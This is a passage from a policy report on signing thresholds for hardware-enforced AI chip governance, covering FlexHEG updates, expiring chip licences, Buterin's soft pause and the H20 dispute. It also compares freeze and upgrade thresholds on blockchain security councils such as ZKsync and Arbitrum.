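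The treaty report therefore leans towards agreements that use the chips only to verify compliance, if such agreements can deal with the risks. A state that caught its rival cheating could immediately abandon the limits too, so states would gain less by cheating first. But such an agreement could collapse very quickly, because every side would have many unrestricted chips ready for the methods it had promised not to use.

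### Throttling one state's chips

Replacing unanimity with a supermajority would stop a single state from blocking updates. States could hold different numbers of votes, and the treaty report suggests that a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to get a vote too. But a supermajority rule would also let a coalition throttle the type of chip or AI model that one rival depends on, because of a political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. The restriction could look neutral because it would apply to that type everywhere. The report finds no clear way to guarantee that rules treat states equally.

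Selective throttling is a serious problem for a low restricting threshold. The calculation that supported four votes out of nine assumed that signers want the same outcome and disagree only about the evidence. If some signers want a rival's chips to run slowly, four votes for a restriction may not be evidence of danger. Separate thresholds would then make the problem worse, because the four could impose the throttle and the victim would need five allies to remove it.

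States that expect to be targets would insist on enough votes to block a rule alone, which pushes the required supermajority back towards unanimity. If there are 100 votes and an update needs k of them, a state needs 101 − k votes for a veto. Five states can each have a veto only if k is at least 81, because together they need 5 × (101 − k) votes, and at 81 they hold every vote. To leave half the votes for everyone else, k must be at least 91. The treaty report predicts that major states will bargain for this kind of position, so it concentrates on unanimity among a few signers.

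There is also a case for letting the other states overrule one state, since that state might be using AI to gain power over them. The treaty report suggests that states might accept the risk of being outvoted if none of them knew who would be in the minority. That is more plausible before one country has a clear lead in AI.

Elsewhere, the same report does use an asymmetric threshold, for chips that need a licence to keep running. A signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to sign. Petrie and colleagues also mention the opposite arrangement, in which every government in a group must sign the licence, so any one of them can withhold it.

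### Accepting the veto

Another option is to treat the power to stop everyone's chips as a safeguard. If AI development could endanger all of humanity, it may be reasonable to let it continue only while every major state consents. The treaty report also discusses vetoes as a way to preserve the balance of power. A state that was falling behind could threaten to disable a leader's chips, and the leader would have a reason to slow down or share its technology. The report predicts that states would mostly bargain with this power and seldom use it.

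A veto would be easier to accept if it stopped chips used for research and development but not chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems. The chips running finished models could follow a baseline ruleset that permits ordinary use and prevents research, so a diplomatic dispute would halt new training runs without interrupting services people already rely on. This requires the guarantee processor to distinguish research from ordinary use.

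### A permanent minimum

A baseline ruleset could permit work that is too small to be dangerous or that the authorities have already judged safe. For small-scale work, a chip would check that it belongs to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, so nobody could combine many such clusters into a large one. For approved work, an authority would sign a particular model with its safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, and every chip would accept it from then on.

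The treaty report compares this minimum to a bill of rights. If the minimum covered most uses outside research, majority extensions would be less necessary, because a ruleset's expiry would no longer shut everything down. States might also accept a supermajority more readily if they could fall back on the minimum when they lost a vote. Major states would probably still reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

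In 2024 Petrie and colleagues wanted chips to be able to return to a permanently approved version, so that compulsory updates couldn't make the rules ever more intrusive. The 2025 reports keep the idea, but if signers can't revoke the right to use that version, they also can't force owners to repair it, and owners can go on using any loophole it contains. Petrie and Aarne add that guaranteeing owners generous minimum rights would weaken every future rule, while guaranteeing very few would be almost the same as guaranteeing none.

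Permanent approval of a model is an unlocking update that no number of signatures can reverse. Petrie and colleagues point out that people may discover how to misuse the model long after its approval. By the cost calculation, permanent approval should therefore need more signatures than an ordinary unlock. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine the international rules.

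### Limiting future rules

Signers could also protect themselves by agreeing in advance on what no update may do. For instance, a permanent ban on singling out one state's chips would make a supermajority less threatening. But the chips would need a precise definition of unfair treatment to enforce the ban, and a rule written in purely technical terms can still target one state.

According to Petrie and colleagues, the chip's designers would have to create a formal language for writing rules and use it to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", which means requiring a chip to report to an authority. A bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change would then reject any update that broke the limits. The language must be able to express rules for technology that doesn't exist yet, but be simple enough for people to work out what a rule allows. The bottom layer must also be correct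 from the start. Even if all this worked, the signers might decline to limit their own power.

The overview by Petrie and colleagues includes a more modest alternative, called a binding commitment. The owner of some chips accepts a ruleset for a fixed period, cannot withdraw during that time, and can prove this to others. Two rivals could make matching commitments and renew them before they expire, so a failure to renew would warn the other side. The rule is very asymmetric, because the owner's consent is enough to restrict the chips but nobody can unlock them before the period ends. However, each state applies it only to its own chips, so no coalition can use it against a rival.

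### A ratchet towards permissiveness

The treaty report describes a limit that would be easier to build, a ratchet under which future updates can only make the rules more permissive. The simplest version needs no special code, because when updates are voluntary, a chip's owner can decline a new restriction even if all nine signers have approved it.

The advantage is that owners know in advance the strictest rules their chips could face. Nobody can later add a rule that makes the chips report to an authority or lets a government switch them off. This assurance matters most to buyers who distrust the signers, and they might refuse chips without it.

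The main objection is that this ratchet prevents regulators from starting with loose rules and tightening them as evidence of danger appears, which they usually want to do. It also rules out compulsory repairs.

The treaty report describes one situation in which the ratchet might make sense. In it, a major AI incident convinces governments that the danger is real but leaves them unsure how far it extends. They pause frontier research and introduce new chips that block all large workloads except those known to be safe. At first these chips run only approved models in a few data centres. As the signers approve more exceptions, research moves onto the new chips and the pause ends. Because the rules start out strict, the only change anyone expects to need is to loosen them.

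The signers would keep some influence over owners who skip an update. Chips used for research could block the transfer of advanced models to any chip that can't prove it runs a later version with the required safeguards. Owners who wanted the newest models would then have a reason to accept tighter rules. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues considered similar pressure as an alternative to compulsory updates but were unsure it would be strong enough.

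Algorithmic progress could defeat the plan by making workloads small enough to escape the original ban dangerous, because the signers would be unable to lower the limit. A ratchet towards caution would let signers respond to new dangers, but every mistaken restriction would be permanent or need near-unanimous agreement to remove.

### Updates every ten minutes

The original concept called for much faster decisions than a three-month cycle allows. Dalrymple (2025) suggested in *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, that policies should be updatable about every ten minutes, so that governments could use the chips to respond to an AI catastrophe as it happened. The updates could be broadcast over a one-way link, so an isolated data centre could receive them without sending anything out.

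Several governments could hardly negotiate a new ruleset in ten minutes. They would have to approve emergency rules in advance, delegate the decision to officials on duty, or accept fewer signatures in a crisis. Dalrymple does not say how many signatures would be required. The expiry dates in the treaty report suggest one solution. A few signers could impose a restriction that would lapse within days unless all the signers confirmed it. Since rollback protection blocks a return to older firmware, the emergency update would have to include the previous rules and switch back to them when the restriction expired. Signers would also need to prevent a small group from renewing the restriction each time it lapsed.

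Dalrymple also wants the existing quorum to be able to change the quorum. One country or a few allies could start the system and later admit other signers without replacing any hardware. However, the original quorum would let the founders refuse to give up control. States invited to buy the chips early would have only a promise of a vote later.

Dalrymple's third requirement is that updates should be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly, so that signers can make credible promises about what they will never do with the mechanism. Two months later, the overview report, which he co-wrote, judged this feature infeasible for early versions. He is more hopeful about the software, arguing that HACMS, a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2013 to 2017, showed that programmers can build systems with no exploitable bugs, and that AI should make the necessary proofs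 much easier to produce. However, a proof that firmware follows its specification can't show that the specification captures what the signers meant by a fair rule.

Dalrymple also rules out any secret mechanism for shutting chips down. Governments could block certain computations, but only under policies they had disclosed to the chips' owners. A coalition could still throttle a rival's chips, but the rival would know which rule was responsible.

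### Later assessments

IFP, a US think tank, later proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop the hardware into a mature prototype. The proposal presents the chips mainly as a way to prove claims about AI systems without revealing secrets, with enforcement as an option. It still includes secure updates, to patch flaws and to change policies, but doesn't discuss who would sign them or how many signatures they would need.

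*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on whether to restrict openly released AI models, supports FlexHEG as one layer of protection among several. One advantage it cites is that updatable rules avoid a build-up of obsolete regulation. That advantage depends on the signing threshold, because under unanimity an obsolete rule remains until every signer agrees to remove it, however easy the firmware is to change.

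The same paper notes that FlexHEG would depend on the cooperation of very few companies, essentially NVIDIA to design frontier chips and TSMC to make them. A group of states could share the signing keys equally and still rely on firms in one or two countries to install them correctly. Older chips would also keep working for years with few or no controls. During that time, a restriction would apply mostly to owners of new hardware, and an owner with a large stock of old chips could vote for it and be little affected.

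In 2025 Petrie and Aarne hoped FlexHEG would be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the major data centres planned for that decade. They estimated that chips with FlexHEG built in would displace older chips from frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said this kind of on-chip metering still needed research and development. It described the guarantee processor as easier to protect than security circuits spread across a chip, but also as a single point of failure, and noted that nobody had published how much the processor would slow the chip down.

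That review also argues for a lower standard of physical security, under which inspectors could detect tampering but the chip would not have to prevent it. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough to verify what chips have done, but for binding rules about future use, they want a chip that disables itself before an attacker can remove the controls. Otherwise, a state willing to be caught could open the enclosures and unlock its own chips without any signatures.

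## Chips that stop unless their licence is renewed

Some proposals enforce their rules through chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed. Each licence is a short signed message that permits a set period of use or a set number of operations. The signers can therefore restrict every chip by not renewing its licence.

### Why designers avoid a stop message

A stop message has to reach the chip, and the chip's owner controls the connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. Smuggled and stolen chips are likely to be in that position. If the chip needs regular licences instead, an owner who blocks all incoming messages also blocks the next licence, and the chip stops anyway. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the control that stops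 a train when the driver lets go.

Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among an AI chip's computing circuits. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or routing data. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100.

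The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. A data centre that loses electricity for a minute would therefore need new licences before it could restart, even if the old ones would have lasted for days. The allowance is measured in operations, so an idle chip doesn't use it up. An owner who expected a freeze could save up allowance, unless the authoriser limited how many licences it gave out at once.

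### Buterin's soft pause

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a simpler licence. Industrial-scale AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. Buterin prefers to regulate AI through legal liability, and would add the licence only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

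Because all three signatures are required, any one body can stop every industrial AI chip within about a week by withholding its signature, and all three must agree before the chips can start again. Two other rules show the effect of a lower or broader requirement.

| Signatures needed each week | Refusals or lost keys that stop every chip | Stolen keys that could keep chips running | Chance of an accidental stop within a year |
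|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 79% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | less than 1 in a million |

The last column assumes that each body independently misses 1% of its deadlines, or about one every two years, through a technical fault or an internal dispute. Under Buterin's rule, even signers this reliable would probably stop the world's AI chips by accident in the first year. The figure for five of nine is too optimistic, because bodies that use the same signing software could all fail together.

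Longer licences would reduce the risk of an accidental stop. If each licence lasted two weeks and the bodies issued a new one every week, the chips would stop only after two missed weeks in a row, and the yearly risk when all three bodies must sign would fall from 79% to about 4%. But a deliberate pause could then take up to two weeks to begin.

Changing the rule to two of three would remove the single veto. The other two signatories could then keep the chips running without the consent of the body that has no military ties, which would defeat much of the purpose of including it. Buterin considers militaries the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, so he has a reason to want a veto for a civilian body. The rule could make that body's signature compulsory, but then it could again stop all the chips alone. Under a five-of-nine rule, civilian bodies would need to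 hold five keys to be sure of blocking a licence that all the others supported.

The formula for nine signers also works for three. Suppose each body is right 70% of the time, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each week that a real danger requires a stop. Stopping on a single refusal is then justified only if missing the danger is at least 2,300 times as bad as a needless stop. If it is 1,000 times as bad, stopping should take two refusals, so the licence should need two of the three signatures to renew. Someone who thinks the danger is human extinction may readily accept a ratio above 2,300. However, the result depends on the weekly chance of danger, which nobody knows.

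### All chips or none

The signatures in Buterin's scheme don't name a particular chip. Once the three bodies publish them, anyone can copy them to any chip, so the bodies have no practical way to license one device without licensing all the others. He adds that chips could require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain (a public ledger). That would stop the bodies from quietly licensing a favoured user.

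This prevents the signers from singling out one country. To stop a rival's chips, a coalition would have to stop its own as well. It couldn't withhold the signatures from the rival alone, because the rival would need only one copy, from any source. The rule also makes exemptions difficult. Buterin expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He prefers a limit that applies equally to everyone, and contrasts it with export controls, which are based on the assumption that only one side can be trusted.

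The equality is incomplete, though, because older chips would need no licence and could keep running through a pause.

The same rule makes a mistaken freeze as large as possible. If one laboratory is doing something dangerous, the signers must either let it continue or stop every laboratory, along with every company and public service that depends on industrial AI chips. They can't try a restriction in one place first or restore the most important services before the rest, so they might hesitate to use the pause even when they have good evidence of danger. Excluding consumer hardware limits the damage, but it doesn't help a hospital that uses AI through a distant data centre.

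Each of Petrie's licences, by contrast, answers a request from a particular security block, so the authoriser can refuse one owner and supply everyone else. This can limit the effects of a mistake, but it also allows an abuse aimed at one country. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips, a thousand blocks on each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Buterin's bodies would produce three signatures a week between them, few enough for officials to consider each one. Only automated systems could sign two billion a day, so a fault in those systems could stop chips without any official deciding to.

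### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut communications

Chips with expiring licences depend on keys and communication links that have to work for as long as the chips do. Petrie considers three ways these could fail.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, specialised hardware to store the keys, and strict control of access to the buildings. This protection is especially important because the manufacturer would build the matching public keys into the circuits, which would prevent anyone from replacing them by mistake or fraud, but also after a loss. If licences needed signatures from all three of three bodies, losing one body's key and all its backups would permanently disable every chip. A rule requiring five of nine signatures could survive the loss of any four keys.

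A stolen key causes the opposite failure, because the thief could issue unlimited licences and so disable the off-switch. Petrie's main remedy is to require several independent parties to sign, so that one theft isn't enough. Buterin's three-of-three requirement therefore protects well against theft but poorly against loss. Backing up a key reduces the risk of losing it, but each extra copy gives a thief another target.

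Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit what a thief could unlock. This would undermine an all-or-nothing rule, because if the manufacturer sold each batch in a different region, the signers could withhold one region's licence and renew the others. A scheme meant to treat all countries equally would have to use the same keys in every chip, so a thief who stole them could unlock every chip.

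The third failure is a broken connection between the chips and the authoriser. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, to leave time to restore contact, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. Buterin's scheme is easier to keep running in an emergency because the chips don't need to send anything, so a radio station could broadcast the week's signatures to a whole continent. But the chips would need a trustworthy clock or some other way to tell this week's signatures from last week's. Petrie's random numbers solve that problem, but they require the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which operators of isolated data centres may see as a possible leak.

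Petrie does not settle who would authorise the licences, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. Flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate users from using their chips, although chip designers already manage similar risks with other circuits.

### The pause-button proposal

A faster route is to add licensing to existing chips through firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls that would halt AI training above a certain amount of computation. The paper estimates that firmware licensing could be ready within a year but rates its resistance to tampering as low. Most of the plan's mechanisms come from the survey by Scher and Thiergart.

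Under this plan, a national regulator or treaty body licenses each chip for a set number of operations. When these run out, the owner must apply for a new licence, and the chip slows severely or stops until the licence arrives. Renewal could be automatic in normal times. To pause AI development, the authority would stop renewing licences. Owners could receive licences on physical media, so the system would also work in data centres with no internet connection.

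A budget for each chip doesn't by itself limit the size of a training run, because an owner can spread the work over more chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could similarly get around caps on individual devices by splitting one large run into many small ones. The authority would therefore have to track each owner's use across all their chips, or refuse renewals so widely that ordinary users' chips stopped too.

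The proposal cites as a precedent Intel's On Demand service, which activates features on Xeon processors after sale. This shows that a manufacturer can control what a chip does once a customer owns it. But if an Intel activation failed, the customer would go without one feature, while a failed licence renewal could make the whole chip unusable.

The authority could refuse a licence if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner had links to a banned organisation, or if new export controls covered it. The last reason would let a government apply a new rule to chips it had already allowed a foreign customer to buy. Buterin designed the soft pause to rule out such selective refusal. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify how many signatures a licence needs. If a single national regulator issues the licences, that regulator alone can stop chips anywhere.

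### China's questions about the H20

Fear that chips could be shut down from abroad affected the chip trade before any law required them to have that feature. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

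The suspicion had some basis in American politics. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, had told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The draft Chip Security Act didn't go that far. It avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

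NVIDIA replied the next day that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). By 12 August the Chinese authorities had nonetheless sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

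In early August NVIDIA published a broader rejection, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It states that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches, and calls such controls a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to read the encrypted messages, and researchers later found basic flaws in the system. NVIDIA also lists equipment that contains its processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic controls.

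Parts of NVIDIA's argument apply only to some designs. The company objects especially to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but Buterin's licence would be public and known to every buyer. Few of the machines on NVIDIA's list would need the industrial-scale chips he wants to cover. Under a five-of-nine rule, no single key is a point of failure, though under a three-of-three rule every key is. NVIDIA's strongest objection applies to every version. Users cannot remove a control built into the hardware, so any flaw in it lasts for the life of the chip.

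NVIDIA has since been more flexible about tracking. It developed voluntary software that shows customers where their chips are but doesn't let outsiders intervene, according to the investment site Parameter. In November 2026 Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act were feasible, Newsroom America reported. Neither step involves stopping a chip remotely. That month NVIDIA also stopped selling AI chips to China, although the US government had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Hidden controls had strained this trade, but so had Washington's effective ban on H20 sales for part of 2025.

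The dispute suggests that some states will refuse to buy chips that need a jointly signed licence, because other states could stop the chips. Having one of nine votes wouldn't reassure them, because under a five-of-nine rule any five of the other eight could still withhold the licence. A state can be certain of keeping its chips running only if its own signature is enough, as in the treaty report's option of a licence that any one major state could sign.

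### Whether chips should stop by default

Two systems with the same thresholds can behave very differently in a crisis, depending on whether the chips continue or stop by default. Suppose restricting chips takes four of nine signers and keeping them running takes six, but war or a cyberattack has put three signers out of contact. If the chips continue by default, restricting them takes four of the remaining six signers. If they stop by default, all six must sign the next licence, so a single refusal stops the chips.

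People who fear a fast-moving danger will see stopping by default as an advantage. Governments may disagree about the evidence or be unable to meet, and a chip that continues by default would go on training a dangerous model in the meantime. Stopping by default also stops chips that nobody can find. Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. He thinks the time gained by a pause would be very valuable, because a year of preparation in an emergency could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

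The same arithmetic is also an argument against these licences, because lost keys, software faults, budget disputes and wars have the same effect as a vote to stop, even though none of them is evidence that AI has become dangerous. The claim that an unused pause does little harm holds only if the weekly signatures arrive reliably and buyers believe that they will. The H20 dispute suggests that distrust can be costly even when chips have no known off-switch.

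If the licence covered only research, as in the FlexHEG variant that lets finished models keep running, a false alarm would do less harm and the signers could accept a lower threshold for stopping. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks might license only particular models or approved workloads.

Even a reliable off-switch would work only temporarily. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects that anything a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later, and his scheme doesn't cover laptops.

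## Freeze and upgrade thresholds on blockchain networks

Some blockchain networks already let a few signers stop the system but require more signatures to restart it or change its code. The clearest examples are rollups, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and record the results on it. Users' deposits are held in programs on Ethereum called contracts, so anyone who can rewrite the contracts can freeze or take the money. Many rollups give part of this power to a security council, a group of technical experts and companies who each hold a key.

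### ZKsync's thresholds

The rollup ZKsync set up a twelve-member council in August 2024. Any three members could stop the network for 12 hours, which ZKsync calls a soft freeze. Nine could impose a seven-day hard freeze or end either kind of freeze early. ZKsync's *Schedule 2*, the published emergency procedure, still lists these outdated thresholds. In April 2026, ZKsync's token holders approved a plan from the ZKsync Security Council (2026) to shrink the council to eight members, and *Schedule 3* gives the thresholds now in force.

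| Action | Twelve members | Eight members |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze for 12 hours | 3 | 3 |
| Freeze for 7 days | 9 | 6 |
| End a freeze early | 9 | 6 |
| Approve an upgrade that token holders have passed | 6 | 4 |
| Emergency upgrade, with no token vote | 9, plus 5 Guardians and 3 Foundation signers | 6, plus 5 Guardians and 3 Foundation signers |

The plan kept every threshold at the same share of the council except the one for a soft freeze, which the council wanted to require a minimum number of members whatever the council's size. But leaving that number at three gave any three members more power. In a council of twelve, the other nine could end a freeze that three members had imposed without good reason, but in a council of eight, only five others remain, one fewer than the six needed. The smallest group that can both impose a soft freeze and keep it in place has therefore fallen from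 four to three.

The same three members can also block a repair. While the network is frozen, only an emergency upgrade can go through, and that needs six council signatures. The expiry limits the three members' power, because after 12 hours anyone, including an ordinary user, can lift the freeze.

An emergency upgrade on ZKsync needs approval from the council, the Guardians and the ZKsync Foundation. Each has to reach its own threshold, so even all eight council members can't change the code without the other two bodies. An ordinary upgrade takes fewer signatures but much longer. After the token vote, the Guardians have three days to veto the upgrade, or seven if two of them ask for more time. The council then has up to 30 days to approve it, and a final 24-hour wait follows.

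Six council members can also reset the threshold for a soft freeze to any number from one to six. This fits the principle that changing a threshold should take at least as many signatures as the highest threshold the change could affect. The rule also means six members could let any single member stop the network for 12 hours.

### Freezes that can't be repeated

A 12-hour limit on a freeze does little if the same people can freeze the network again as soon as it expires. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2024) found this flaw when it audited ZKsync's governance code. ZKsync had meant to allow only one freeze between upgrades, but the code did not enforce this rule. A malicious or hijacked council could have kept the network frozen indefinitely by repeating soft freezes, or by alternating hard freezes with brief releases.

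ZKsync fixed the code so that the council can follow a soft freeze with a hard one, for a total of about seven and a half days, but then cannot freeze again until an emergency upgrade has passed. That upgrade can include permission for another freeze, so a longer freeze is possible only if the Guardians and the Foundation agree. The same rule would suit emergency restrictions on AI chips.

A proposal for Aztec, a rollup designed for privacy, shows the danger of a pause with no expiry. KevinLomax's *[Upgrade Proposal (Concept Only)] Beskar Council* would let six of eight council members pause the network but not restart it. Restarting would require holders of 75% of the staked tokens (deposits that give their owners a say in running the network) to move to a new version. The proposal would raise this threshold from the usual 51% during a pause to make a malicious upgrade harder.

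A critic on Aztec's forum replied that, once the council had paused the network, anyone with 25% of the stake could keep it frozen forever. That stakeholder could then demand that users either accept a change that took some of their money or lose access to all of it. The proposal's author acknowledged the risk and called it a trade-off. An AI chip regime that is easy to lock and hard to unlock would create the same opportunity for blackmail.

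### Direction, speed and duration

ZKsync requires fewer signatures to start a soft freeze than to end one early, so its thresholds depend on the direction of the change. They also depend on speed, since changing the code immediately takes more signatures than changing it after a vote and a delay.

Taiko, another rollup, requires more signatures for faster upgrades, according to *Security Councils in Practice* (July 2026), a comparison by the research group L2BEAT, which monitors rollups. Five of Taiko's nine council members can approve a standard upgrade, which then waits while token holders decide whether to veto it. Seven of nine can make an upgrade take effect immediately, and its contents stay encrypted until then so that attackers can't learn about the flaw it fixes. The two extra signatures compensate for having no delay in which to catch a mistake. Both thresholds are the same whether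 an upgrade permits more or less than before.

For AI chips, these two principles conflict when a restriction is urgent. Taiko's approach suggests that a fast update should need more signatures, because fewer people have time to check it, but the harm from missing a real danger suggests that a restriction should need fewer. ZKsync resolves the conflict by setting higher thresholds for longer-lasting effects. Three council members can stop the network for 12 hours and six can stop it for a week, while a permanent change made without a token vote needs approval from three bodies.

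Unlocking creates less of a conflict because it is rarely urgent. It can require both a high threshold and a waiting period, which would give other states time to object before anyone trains a model that can't be withdrawn.

Other networks also make stopping easy but differ in how the stop ends. On the rollup Optimism, the foundation that supports the network can act alone to pause it, as a "deputy pauser". The pause expires after six months, and nobody can impose another without the explicit approval of the security council. The council can also end the pause early and revoke the foundation's power to pause, but this takes 10 of its 13 signatures. Four council members who sided with the foundation could therefore block it, and the network might stay paused for the full six months. Upgrades need approval from both the council and the foundation.

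Relay, a system for moving funds between blockchains, has the lowest threshold for stopping, because any one member of its council can suspend an address approved to process withdrawals. In the current setup, if only one address has that approval, a single member can halt all new withdrawals. Restoring the address requires a governance action after an investigation. The contract does not set a higher threshold for this, so those who run the system decide how many people must agree. Replacing the central contract or changing the council's membership takes a supermajority.

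| Stop | Who can impose it | Who can end it early | When it ends otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKsync soft freeze | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | anyone can lift it after 12 hours |
| ZKsync hard freeze | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | anyone can lift it after 7 days |
| Optimism deputy's pause | the foundation | 10 of 13 | after 6 months |
| Relay suspension | any one member | governance action | it doesn't expire |

The hard freeze is the only one of the four with equal thresholds for stopping and restarting. It has a status-quo zone, because three, four or five members are too few to impose a freeze but enough to block the early removal of one already in place.

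The rollup Scroll set different signing thresholds for the same group of people. Three of its twelve council members could pause the network, and nine had to sign an upgrade. A quick pause therefore didn't depend on a separate body that might have had its own interests. Optimism does rely on a separate body for quick pauses, because its council needs ten signatures to pause the network. Scroll has since dissolved its council.

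### How quickly councils act

Two incidents on Arbitrum, a rollup whose council needs nine of twelve signatures for any emergency action, suggest that preparing an update can take much longer than signing it. This may weaken the usual argument for a low stopping threshold, which is that collecting many signatures takes too long.

In October 2025, the Arbitrum Foundation told the council at 12:23pm that a software fault needed an urgent fix. Eleven of the twelve members were available to join an emergency call. They received the finished update at 1:48pm, and it took effect 42 minutes later, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). The whole response took just over two hours.

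Another fix, in May 2026, took more than 66 hours. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a flaw that could have blocked future governance decisions. An attack would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, so the council had less reason to hurry. Once the update was ready, the council signed and executed it in 40 minutes. A threshold of three could have saved at most those 40 minutes, unless a smaller group would also have reached a decision sooner.

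A ready-made freeze may therefore save more time than a lower threshold, because nobody has to write and check new code during the emergency. The same is true of emergency restrictions on AI chips that the signers have approved in advance.

L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act, and typically more. It attributes this to the members' careful checking, which it otherwise considers a strength. Some members may also be unwilling to sign under pressure. L2BEAT adds that an attacker could create an emergency to rush the signers into approving something harmful. It says no such attack on a security council has succeeded so far, although thieves often target groups of signers, as in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

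L2BEAT therefore recommends letting the operator, which runs the computers that put transactions in order, pause the network immediately. The pause should be short and end automatically, while the council keeps the power to make lasting changes. The operator could also block only the attacker's transactions for a limited time. This is compatible with L2BEAT's standard for a moderately decentralised rollup, under which nobody may steal funds or freeze them indefinitely without the council's approval.

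For AI chips, the closest equivalent might be a manufacturer or an international inspectorate with the power to halt chips for a few hours. That would be faster than consulting nine governments. But even a brief halt could help one side during a military crisis, and an expiry would limit how long the halt lasts without restricting when it starts. Rivals would therefore have to trust the body that held this power.

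L2BEAT judges these councils partly as a participant. Its staff member Bartek Kiepuszewski was on Arbitrum's council in October 2025, and Scroll's *Security Council Announcement* lists L2BEAT among the first members of the Scroll council.

Rapid response also costs money. According to a report by the ZKsync Security Council (2025), four companies promised to respond within 15 minutes during the council's first year, four more promised to respond within an hour, and the four individual members had nine hours. One reader objected to paying more than $1.1 million a year for a body that had carried out only three genuine emergency upgrades. The 2026 plan cut each member's pay from $8,000 to $3,000 a month, and the eight remaining companies now promise to respond within six hours, which is half the length of a soft freeze.

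The council's report covers fourteen months and lists no freeze of the network. When a thief used a compromised account to create about $5 million worth of ZKsync tokens in April 2025, the council recovered them by offering the thief a safe-harbour deal. There is little evidence of how the thresholds in the table work in real emergencies.

### Two freezes on Arbitrum

Arbitrum's council froze stolen funds twice in 2026. The first freeze followed the theft of about $292 million in an attack on KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. Late on 20 April, New York time, the council froze 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth more than $71 million. It acted with information from law enforcement about the attacker's identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

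The council moved the money without pausing the network. Arbitrum's developers prepared a temporary change to one of its contracts on Ethereum that let the council send a transaction as if it came from the attacker's address. The council used this to send the money to an address from which only a governance decision can release it, and then restored the original contract. The change, transfer and restoration happened in a single step. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the action in detail. It needed the signatures of nine of the council's twelve members.

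Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze, but several worried about the precedent. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the same method could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited it to recovering stolen money. Others asked who could request such an action and what conditions justified bypassing a governance vote. The council had no separate power to freeze one account, so it had used its much broader power to change the code.

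Releasing the money was much slower than freezing it. The release required the agreement of the Arbitrum DAO, the holders of Arbitrum's token. In a preliminary poll, they backed releasing the money to compensate the victims, but Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* described that poll as only the second of many steps. The next steps were a three-day delay and a binding vote lasting 14 to 16 days.

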